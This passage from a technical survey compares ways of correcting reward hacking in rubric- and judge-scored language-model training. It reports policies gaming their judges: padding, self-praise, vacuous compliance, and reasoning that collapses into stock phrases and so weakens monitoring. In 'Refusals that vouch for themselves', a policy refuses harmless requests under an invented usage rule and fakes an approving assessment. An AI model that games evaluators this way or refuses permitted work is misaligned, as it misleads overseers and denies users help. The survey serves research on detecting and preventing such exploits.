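| Sharpening and repair (CARE) | 10.7 | 83.9 | Still rising at step 300 |

The curves support treating sharpening and repair as separate tasks. Sharper criteria produced quick gains that later reversed, probably because they gave the policy new things to exploit. For example, CARE changed one criterion to require at least two named studies, which a policy can satisfy by inventing studies. Li, Song and colleagues note, though, that one can't tell from the curve whether the original criteria or the new ones caused the reversal. Repairs alone kept the policy stable without improving it much.

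Wrong repairs can also make the policy worse. Two frontier models reviewed the exploits that CARE had flagged, and both agreed with 95.2% of them. When CARE had to decide without the anchor, both agreed with only 65.3%, and the policy did worse on InfoBench than one trained on a fixed rubric. This is unsurprising, because a mistaken veto gives good answers a score of zero.

CARE's win rate against the anchors rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three further runs. Against Qwen3-8B, which played no part in training, it rose from 30% to 69% over the same steps, so the gain doesn't come only from imitating the anchors. This is fairly good evidence that quality kept rising, and the review shows that most of the flagged exploits were real. But neither result compares the number of exploits before and after a repair, and the review didn't cover exploits that CARE missed.

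The repairs were also slow to take effect, because each one applies to a single question. With 9,000 questions and 96 per step, a question comes up again only after about 94 steps, so for most questions a criterion added at the first visit could influence training only twice in 300 steps. The average reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, which Li, Song and colleagues attribute partly to the policy being scored with the stricter rubrics. Repairing a single question's rubric is reasonable for the sports script, but a habit that appears across all questions, like self-praise, needs a criterion in every rubric. The comparisons also made each training step 41% slower.

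### Testing an edit before it takes effect

HarnessRL has the most careful test for accepting an edit. It changes three parts of training: the questions the policy sees, the hints it gets while answering, and the rubric. To revise the rubric, a language model looks for *spurious* criteria, which separate answers by something other than quality. For example, only answers that pad their length or flatter the user may satisfy a criterion. Another call to the model proposes a rewrite, and a step called the critic decides whether to accept it.

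The critic regrades the eight answers that the policy has just written, using the new rubric. The policy doesn't change between the two gradings, so any difference comes from the rubric or from randomness in the judge. The critic accepts the rewrite of a spurious criterion only if the average score falls:

$$\Delta=\bar r(Y,c_{\text{old}})-\bar r(Y,c_{\text{new}})>0$$

Here $Y$ is the group of answers and $c$ is the rubric. A higher score would not be evidence that the rubric is better, since a more lenient rubric would also raise the score.

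The fall also has to be between 3.1 and 28.0 points on a 100-point scale. To set the lower limit, Wang, Lin and colleagues graded the same answers repeatedly under the same rubric and took the 95th percentile of the differences, so a smaller change could easily be noise. The upper limit, which blocks edits that are too drastic, is the typical gap between the best and worst answers in a group. The answers also must not all get the same result on any new or rewritten criterion. If an edit fails, the critic returns it with the measurement for another attempt, and after three rounds the old rubric stays. The critic also rejects any edit for which the grading produces no result, which would have caught the placeholder rubric in Wahi's system.

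To measure the effect on training, Wang, Lin and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as a reference judge. It compared the policy's answers in pairs without seeing a rubric. Its rankings agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The table shows the results at the end of training for a policy with 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Same score, both low | Same score, both high | Score disagrees with the reference judge | Score agrees with the reference judge |
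|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 12.0% | 15.6% | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| AMARIS (revises rubrics only) | 13.3% | 13.0% | 29.7% | 44.0% |
| HarnessRL without the critic | 11.1% | 15.2% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| HarnessRL | 10.5% | 13.4% | 27.2% | 48.9% |

Of the methods here, HarnessRL offers the most direct evidence that misleading rewards became less common, with the share of misleading pairs falling from 34.0% to 27.2%. Besides exploits, these pairs include ordinary judging errors and cases where the reference judge considered both responses equally good.

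The critic prevented much wasted editing. By the last 100 steps, only 1.6% of accepted rubric edits undid a recent change to the same criterion, compared with 14.1% without the critic. Three annotators reviewed 200 accepted edits and judged that 82.5% addressed the fault they were meant to fix. The average score on benchmarks outside the training data was 49.8 with the critic and 45.9 without it, though some of that gap may come from the hints, which the critic also tests. The critic used about 18% of the computing time.

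The rule that the average must fall doesn't check which answers lose points. Suppose four of the eight answers praise themselves. One rewrite takes 20 points from each of those four, and another takes 20 points from each of the other four. Both lower the average by 10 points and produce varied results, so both pass. But if all eight answers contain the exploit, the right criterion fails the test, because every answer gets the same result.

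A developer can close both gaps by testing each rewrite on a larger set that mixes flagged answers from the current policy with clean answers from before the exploit spread. Scores for the flagged answers should fall by clearly more than the difference between two gradings under the old instructions, and scores for the clean answers should fall by no more than that difference. The second rewrite in the example would fail this test immediately.

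HarnessRL also limits how far a rubric can drift. The positive weights always add up to 100, so the scale doesn't grow as it does in Meta Policy Optimization. Some of the original criteria keep their wording and a fixed share of the total. The number of edits also falls, from 1,240 in the first 100 steps to 140 in the last 100.

The developer should give each accepted edit a version number and save it with the full text of the instructions, the training step, the fault it targets and the test result. If the log also records the version next to every score, anyone can tell which rubric produced which part of the score curve and regrade old answers under a newer one. Restoring an old version takes seconds, but it doesn't undo what the policy learned under the bad one, so it's worth saving a checkpoint of the policy just before each edit.

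## Written penalties and reward-model retraining compared in one study

The studies of mid-run edits compared revised rubrics with fixed ones, but none also retrained the scorer for comparison. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried both corrections on the same exploits. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a reward model as the main scorer and subtracts penalties that a language model writes during the run. Afterwards, they retrained the reward model on the habits identified in the penalties and trained a new policy on it.

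Baldo and colleagues worked on two tasks, replying to patients as a clinical counselor and writing short stories. Both are hard to capture in a rubric. They cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating AI answers, even with a shared rubric. A reward model trained on people's choices may pick up qualities that nobody managed to write down, but it also picks up unstated biases.

### How Dynalize writes and applies penalties

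Dynalize keeps a list of active penalties, the *buffer*, each of which describes one unwanted behaviour. An answer earns

$$R = S - 0.5\,n$$

Here $S$ is the reward model's score, and $n$ is the number of active penalties whose behaviour a judge finds in the answer. A reply that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, below a reply that scores 1.0 and triggers none. The total can fall below zero, so the penalties also lower the totals of weak answers.

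Three language models share the work:

- **The proposer** is GLM 5.2, a large model. Every five steps it reads 32 rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, with their reward-model scores and the current penalties. Each rollout carries a label showing whether its advantage is positive or negative, and the proposer looks for faults in the positive ones, since training already discourages the rest. It can add at most one penalty at a time, and only with evidence from two or more groups.
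- **A second check** compares the proposed penalty with the active ones and rejects it if it covers the same behaviour.
- **The judge** is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller and cheaper model that checks every rollout against all active penalties in one call. With 512 rollouts a step for 200 steps, it makes about 102,000 calls, while the proposer runs about 40 times.

The buffer drops a penalty when no sampled rollout triggers it any more. The proposer runs in the background, so training never waits for it. A revised buffer takes effect with the next batch of rollouts.

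The proposer can only find a habit that is already fairly common. If replies were independent, a habit present in 1% of them would show up in two groups of the sample only about 4% of the time. The chance is 47% for a habit present in 5% of replies and 84% for one present in 10%. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent an exploit before the policy shows it.

The duplicate check seems to miss many overlapping penalties. Five of the 20 penalties in the counseling run concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for, such as why an exercise calms the nervous system. Each active one subtracts another 0.5, and the average reward-model score in that task ended near 1. Retiring penalties also has a drawback. In creative writing, a penalty against excessive length was added to the buffer at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45.

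### Quality with and without the penalties

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the policy for 200 steps in each task, once on the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. They estimated true quality with outside benchmarks. For counseling they used MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. For fiction they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

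| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy without penalties earned a higher reward-model score but wrote worse answers. The quality of its answers rose early and then fell while its score kept rising. With penalties, quality fell much less after its peak. In counseling, it fell by 0.12 points, compared with 0.32 without penalties.

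The 0.45-point lead in counseling overstates what a careful developer would gain, because they could stop training at the best checkpoint. Compared with that checkpoint, the penalised policy's final lead is 0.15 points overall and 0.07 on clinical accuracy. About half of the 0.45-point lead comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The penalties target those faults, so the improvement is real, but it is mostly in style.

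GLM 5.2 both writes the penalties and judges the benchmark, so its scores are presumably biased against the habits it penalizes. Baldo and colleagues had Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rate the same counseling conversations, and the penalised policy still led by 0.46 and 0.64 points, which largely resolves the concern about bias for counseling. They report no such check for the stories, and the results in each task come from one run with penalties and one without.

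### Replies that open with "Okay"

In one published conversation, a patient says that prayer is all they can do about their stress, and the policy trained on the reward model alone begins its reply "Okay, I hear you". That opening is fine in a single reply, but across 1,000 held-out conversations, the share of replies that open with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

With Dynalize, the habit at first spread in the same way. It stopped spreading once a penalty that explicitly covered it entered the buffer. This was probably the penalty from step 47 against casual filler at the start of a reply, the only one of the 20 whose description mentions "Okay". The judge sees only one reply and its conversation, so it can't detect how many other replies begin the same way. The penalty therefore deducts 0.5 for every filler opening, including harmless ones. This does little harm here, because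 a reply loses nothing of value without its "Okay". Penalizing every instance of a habit like asking two questions at once would do more harm, because counselors are sometimes right to do that.

Some of the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of the run despite the penalties, including filler openings, stacked questions and telling patients what they had realised before they had said so. Rarer habits, such as explaining why a technique works or reassuring the patient that an exercise won't be a burden, disappeared within a few steps, and the buffer retired their penalties. One sample reply from the penalised policy opens with "Got it.", which is hard to tell apart from the filler that was penalised.

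By the break-even condition for a patch, a habit that persists may still add more to the reward model's score than the penalty subtracts, at least when it is worded in ways the judge misses. Baldo and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 in both tasks, although the two reward models score on very different scales, so a weight that is adequate for counseling may be too weak for stories.

Over 90% of the final replies from the policy trained without penalties triggered at least one penalty on the full list, and the average was more than four per reply. The penalised policy averaged fewer than two. The unpenalised average had almost tripled during training, so it must have started at around one and a half, which means the penalties mainly kept the habits from becoming more frequent. However, the same judge applied the penalties during training and in this check, so any wording it missed in training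 it would also miss here.

### Patterns in the reasoning

In creative writing, the policy trained on the reward model alone settled on one theme. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The reasoning it wrote before each story also became repetitive. The share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

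The reward model never scored the reasoning. But the reasoning precedes the story and influences it, so an update that makes a high-scoring story more likely also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. A phrase in the reasoning can therefore spread without being rewarded directly. Baldo and colleagues point out that this matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to monitor it, and they learn less from reasoning that has collapsed into stock phrases. An audit of only the final answers would miss the change.

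### Training on whole conversations

A reward model that scores a single reply to a stored conversation can't detect that the policy always starts with "Okay", because the policy didn't write the earlier replies. Baldo and colleagues therefore tested whether training on longer exchanges would remove the problem without penalties. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one based on the conversation so far. The rollout's reward was the average score.

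Retraining the reward model didn't help. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. With penalties, MindEval scores stayed high. Some of the 13 penalties from this run repeat ones from the first, including those against asking several questions at once and against offering the patient a choice between two ready-made answers.

Dynalize may penalize habits too lightly in this setting. A conversation loses 0.5 once for each penalty it triggers, however many replies trigger it. If a habit adds $b$ to the score of a reply, using it in one reply out of four adds $b/4$ to the conversation's score, and using it in all four adds $b$, for the same deduction. Repeating the habit after its first use therefore brings no further deduction, even though repetition is what makes "Okay" a fault.

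### Retraining the reward model on the same habits

By the end of the first counseling run, Baldo and colleagues had the material needed for retraining, a list of the policy's exploits and thousands of replies that contained them. They used these replies to build about 15,000 pairs, each with two replies to the same patient. The preferred reply triggered no penalty and had a reward-model score above the 75th percentile, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model and trained a new one.

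The new reward model picked the preferred reply in 78.61% of test pairs, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the new model alone, quality again rose and then declined while the score kept rising. Adding Dynalize gave better results, but they present these results only as curves, so it isn't clear whether retraining added anything to what the penalties had already achieved.

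The Dynalize run on the new model produced 15 penalties. Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from those of the first run and conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after retraining has corrected specific biases. The two lists overlap more than this suggests. At least six of the 15 describe nearly the same habits as before:

| Habit | Penalties in the first run | Penalties with the retrained reward model |
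|---|---|---|
| Asking several questions at once | 1 | 2 |
| Repeating the patient's words before asking a question | 2 | 2 |
| Putting ready-made answers into a question | 1 | 1 |
| Explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion | 5 | 1 |

Other penalties partly match, such as those against interpreting the patient's experience for them. So the retraining may not have worked for several habits. However, the policy shows some of these habits before any training, and the proposer may have detected them even if the retrained reward model no longer rewarded them. The overall accuracy of 78% doesn't distinguish these explanations, but a paired test of both reward models would have.

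Some habits seem to have disappeared. None of the 15 new penalties is for filler openings like "Okay", though Baldo and colleagues don't report how often such replies occurred under the new model. Some of the new faults are the opposite of the old ones. One penalty is for ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night.", and another is for brief, generic sign-offs. Nearly all the penalties in the first run were for saying too much, and the preferred reply in each new pair had none of those faults. The new model may have learned to reward brevity itself, as one would expect when a feature appears only in the losing replies.

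### How far the retraining result reaches

This one failed attempt is weak evidence against retraining in general, mainly because of how Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred replies. They required a high score from the old reward model, which let its biases into the new data. A reply with a habit that the proposer hadn't yet named could be preferred partly because the old model overrated that habit. Pairs chosen this way made up a third of the new training set. Labels from psychologists or a stronger judge would have avoided this problem.

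They also retrained only once. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trains the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answers 1,000 instructions, a larger reward model picks the better answers in place of human labellers, and the new reward model trains on the result before the policy trains again. Exploitation shrank each round, mostly in the first three, and a small amount remained after the fourth. Keeping the pairs from all earlier rounds worked far better than training on only the latest ones, and restarting the policy from its original weights was more reliable than continuing from a policy that had already learned exploits. The models were tiny (the policy had 410 million parameters), but most settings had eight runs, and the labels didn't depend on the model under repair. The adversarial training by Bukharin and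 colleagues also needed two rounds before its attack stopped working.

Even so, retraining may never remove every bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence despite earlier work on all three. A repair can also fail under longer training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects faulty reward functions in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. New policies trained on the corrected functions performed nearly optimally, but in the blood-sugar simulation they got worse when trained for much longer than during the repair.

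Dynalize also had an advantage unrelated to its penalties being written in words: they changed throughout the run as the policy did, while the retrained reward model stayed fixed for 200 steps. A fairer test would train a new policy with the final list of 20 penalties held fixed. If quality declined there too, the benefit would come from correcting the reward during the run, and a developer who could retrain a reward model every few dozen steps might do as well. This explanation fits the results of Meta Policy Optimization, where a rubric that changed during training beat fixed prompts.

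The study also provides little evidence for choosing between revising and retraining when the main scorer is a prompted judge. The reward model in Dynalize takes no instructions, so the written penalties can't stop it from overrating a habit. They can only lower the score afterwards, using a second model that makes its own errors. A developer with a prompted judge could tell it to stop rewarding the habit, but nobody has compared that with retraining the same judge while a policy trains on it.

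Baldo and colleagues consider their method more efficient because it needs neither a new reward model nor restarting the policy's training. Avoiding the restart does save compute, but the method also requires a judge call for every rollout throughout training.

### Other comparisons of the two corrections

No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train policies against the same exploit under both corrections. Li and colleagues present updating rubrics as the counterpart of retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback, which they call costly and slow, but their CARE experiments include no retrained scorer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists the evolving penalties of *DR Tulu* and a judge fine-tuned on human annotations as two remedies for reward hacking, but gives no evidence on which works better.

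*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests retraining for a judge that writes out its reasoning. Policies trained under the original Qwen3-4B judge improved only slightly according to a much larger judge, although Qwen3-4B's own scores for them rose quickly. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the larger judge's verdicts led to much stronger policies. The experiment doesn't test giving Qwen3-4B better instructions without retraining it.

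The closest match on fixed answers is *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared instructions with the trained bias detector by Yang and colleagues. It used three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) and 500 items for each of seven biases. One prompt named the bias and warned the judge against it. In another method, self-debiasing, the judge first gave its verdict, then examined it for the named bias and decided again. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the three judges, on four biases where the wrong answer had the attractive feature.

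| Feature of the wrong answer | Standard prompt | Warning in the prompt | Trained detector | Judge reviews its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| Assertive phrasing | 94.7% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 73.5% | 77.5% |

The warning had no effect on length bias and very slightly lowered accuracy on formatting for all three judges. The formatting result is some of the first direct evidence on how well an instruction against format bias works. The warning worked best against invented citations. In those cases, when the judge reviewed its own verdict, it often identified a citation as fake but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

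The trained detector helped with length, which its training had covered, but did worse than the standard prompt on formatting for every judge. Yin and colleagues argue that this favors instructions, because a new bias needs only a new description, though they add that a detector trained on the new biases would probably do better. Naming the bias mattered for length in particular. Claude's accuracy was 94.0% without reviewing its verdicts, 94.8% when it reviewed them for "any systematic bias", and 98.6% when told to look for length.

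Yang and colleagues built the length items, so both the detector and the review may have gained by favouring short answers. The other three features appear only on wrong answers, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, so the items don't test how a judge would treat a correct answer with headings or citations.

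## How policies get around a corrected judge

After a correction changes what the judge rewards, training still reinforces whatever scores best. That may be an honest answer, but it may also be the old exploit reworded, an exploit the judge's instructions don't mention, or a sentence that appears to meet a new criterion but doesn't.

| Route | Example | Sign in the training log |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | After a patch against self-praise, answers end "These are the figures a specialist would give you." | The judge flags the behaviour less often, but a reference judge finds it about as often as before |
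| Displacement to another bias | Self-praise disappears and answers grow longer | Both judges flag less self-praise and the average score recovers, but the reference judge's rating of quality doesn't |
| Empty compliance | A new criterion asks for a reason behind each recommendation, and the answer says "There are good reasons for this." | The pass rate on the criterion rises, and the criterion still passes after the relevant content is gone |

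A falling flag rate alone doesn't show whether the policy has dropped the exploit or the training judge has started missing it. Suppose the training judge flags self-praise in 600 of 1,000 answers when the patch takes effect, and in only 100 of 1,000 after a hundred more steps. If a reference judge finds self-praise in 120 of the later answers, the policy has mostly unlearned the habit. If the reference judge finds it in 400, the training judge now catches only a quarter of the cases, and the penalty may no longer meet the break-even condition.

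Of the three routes, displacement has the most direct support. Lyu and colleagues saw it when they blocked an exploited pattern, and Baldo and colleagues found some new faults after they retrained their reward model. Studies have measured empty compliance well, but mostly in judges that nobody had patched. For rewording, no study discussed here has tracked a judge's detection rate after a patch. The closest evidence is a policy that got past a judge whose prompt already warned against the behaviour.

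### Refusals that vouch for themselves

That policy appears in a study by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, which scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. Some of these judges learned to output a score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

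$$r = 1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

Here $s$ is the reference judge's score and $\hat s$ is the score from the judge in training. An unreadable score earned −1. Liu and colleagues then trained three small policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score their answers to 1,000 held-out requests during training.

Every policy trained with a judge that output only a score ended up exploiting it. The training score climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's score fell. Larger judges of this kind only delayed the exploitation. With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

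In the policy that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, an exploit caused the steep rise. They read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused a harmless request, such as writing an essay about good habits, and cited a usage rule it had invented. It then marked the answer as finished and added what looked like someone else's assessment calling the refusal correct. In the published example, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the answer contained nothing adversarial, and gave it 9 out of 9.

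The exploit also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it preferred them only 39% of the time, and policies trained from two Qwen models did not reach the same level. But another Llama policy, trained under a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. This policy added requirements to the user's request, chosen so that its own answer met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

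Liu and colleagues also tried to patch the exploit by changing instructions, without success. Preliminary runs had produced adversarial answers, so the scoring prompt included a rule and some formatting safeguards against them from the start. After finding the refusals, Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format, content and structure to target the pattern and added rules to the system prompt, but the reference judge still failed to detect the pattern. They give no scores for these attempts, and they tested the edits on a policy that had already perfected the exploit, not in a new training run.

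The new prompt in *OPD Before RL* probably worked better because its judge could check a claim of completeness against the answer. A refusal is harder to check because it is sometimes the right answer, and the judge has to know which usage rules really apply. Listing those rules in the judge's instructions might therefore work better than warning it about manipulation, but this is untested.

How the judge learned also seems to matter. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained by reinforcement learning, without first imitating the reference judge's reasoning, agreed with the reference judge almost as well as one that had imitated it first (85.1 against 85.9 out of 100). But policies trained under the judge that skipped imitation scored poorly with the reference judge. One explanation is that imitation passes on the reference judge's blind spots, so the same answers fool both. If so, a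 developer who retrains a judge on a reference judge's verdicts shouldn't rely on that reference judge to audit the result. Adding a second model wouldn't have been enough here, since GPT-4.1 was fooled too. Counting refusals, or reading ten answers from the point where the score began to rise steeply, would have revealed the trick.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Empty compliance can be simple. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The policy's answer states only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this *vacuous credit*: a high score on a criterion when the answer lacks the information or action the criterion requires.

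To measure it, they took 1,000 training answers that the judge had credited and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that met the criterion and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. The judges then scored the edited answers.

| Judge | Credit that survives deleting the required content | Credit that survives deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
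| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The right-hand column shows how much credit disappears after an edit that shouldn't matter. Deleting the required content reduced GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 points more than such an edit did, and GPT-5.4-mini's by 25 points more. Some deletions may have left traces of the required content, which would make the judges look worse than they are, but hardly by enough to explain 82%. Developers can use the same test to check a new criterion with little effort, because a criterion that keeps passing after such a deletion can be met by text that lacks the required content.

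Fan and Yoon's remedy changes how the judge scores each criterion. Instead of one verdict, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement ($u^{\text{sat}}$), whether it contains the required information or action ($u^{\text{cov}}$), and whether the evidence supports it ($u^{\text{sup}}$). The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

$$\rho = \min(u^{\text{sat}},\,u^{\text{cov}},\,u^{\text{sup}})$$

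If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the criterion adds nothing to the answer's total. That total can't exceed a separate score for how well the answer's claims are supported overall. The capped total is then multiplied by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Padding that lowers $Q$ from 1 to 0.6 multiplies the reward by 0.8, so it increases the reward only if it raises the capped total by more than 25%.

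All these scores come from the same judge, which may make the same mistake in each. A second reward therefore uses a small reader model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer. Fan and Yoon kept only questions that the reader couldn't answer without that text. A vague assurance doesn't help the reader answer them, but the check covers only the facts in a question bank that stays fixed during training.

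MetaRubric also revises the rubric between stages of training. It gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails, and it rewrites ambiguous criteria, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewrite only if the judge's verdicts on held-out answers move closer to those of a panel of stronger judges and a separate review finds that the requirement itself hasn't changed.

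On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of the medical benchmark, policies trained this way scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than policies trained with ordinary GRPO and an unchanging judge. Their margin over Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm but not the scoring, was only −0.3 to +0.7 points. Removing the evidence checks lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 1.2 points. Each figure comes from one run. The main results don't repeat the deletion test under the new scoring, so they don't measure how much vacuous credit remained.

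### Making up for a missed decision

In a weighted sum, points from easy criteria can make up for a missed important one. Suppose a rubric for a question about a newborn's fever gives 5 points for advising urgent medical care and 5 for mentioning fluids, light clothing and a thermometer. An answer that covers only the household tips scores 5/10, the same as one that gives only the urgent advice.

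*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the result on two scales. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew to four times their former length. To the message "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

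The researchers also found this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the edits changed the reward under three ways of scoring the same rubric. A harmless paraphrase moved each reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Criteria grouped word for word | Grouped and rewritten (ProRubric) |
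|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, dropping the crucial advice and naming one more item raises the score. In ProRubric, the paper's method, a language model sorts the criteria once, before training, into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group's description ends with a *failure clause*, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

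In the fever example, the urgent advice and the thermometer might form one group and the other household tips a second. An answer without the urgent advice would then lose the thermometer's points too. But even under ProRubric, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by only 2.2 points, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers already fail the group and have no points in it to lose.

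The researchers trained policies on several versions of the medical rubric to find out what made the difference.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
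| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The answers became 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so a length limit alone would have hidden the symptom. Changing the weights didn't help either. In medicine, implicit aggregation, which gives one score for the whole checklist, did as well as ProRubric without any rewriting, but it doesn't produce the separate verdicts that help with repairs. In science, where criteria require things like a derivation, only ProRubric made a clear difference. It recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while methods that kept the original criteria recovered at most 3.2.

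In medicine, ProRubric regained only about 38% of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a policy can offset a failed group with points from another. Answers from the policy trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so a check every 100 steps would have caught the drop too late.

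### Removing criteria at random

A policy can keep using the same tactic against a fixed rubric. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" on one question, it does so on every question that shares the criterion, at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* tries to disrupt this by leaving out a random share $f$ of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all answers to a question in that step with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The method adds no judge calls.

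The average effect on an answer's lead over its group is only a change of scale. What changes is how reliable the lead is. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ the amount by which the answer's verdict on it exceeds the group average. If $u$ is the answer's total weighted lead under the full rubric and $\tilde u$ its lead after dropout, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

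One answer might lead by 10 points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisy for an answer that relies on one trick and steadier for an answer that is better overall. The researchers offer this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism.

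Dropout should do little against self-praise that sways the judge on every criterion, because this formula doesn't distinguish such self-praise from an answer that is better overall.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both graded the policy on a benchmark whose questions and rubrics did not appear in training. In medicine, the reference judge's score for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

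| Policy size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

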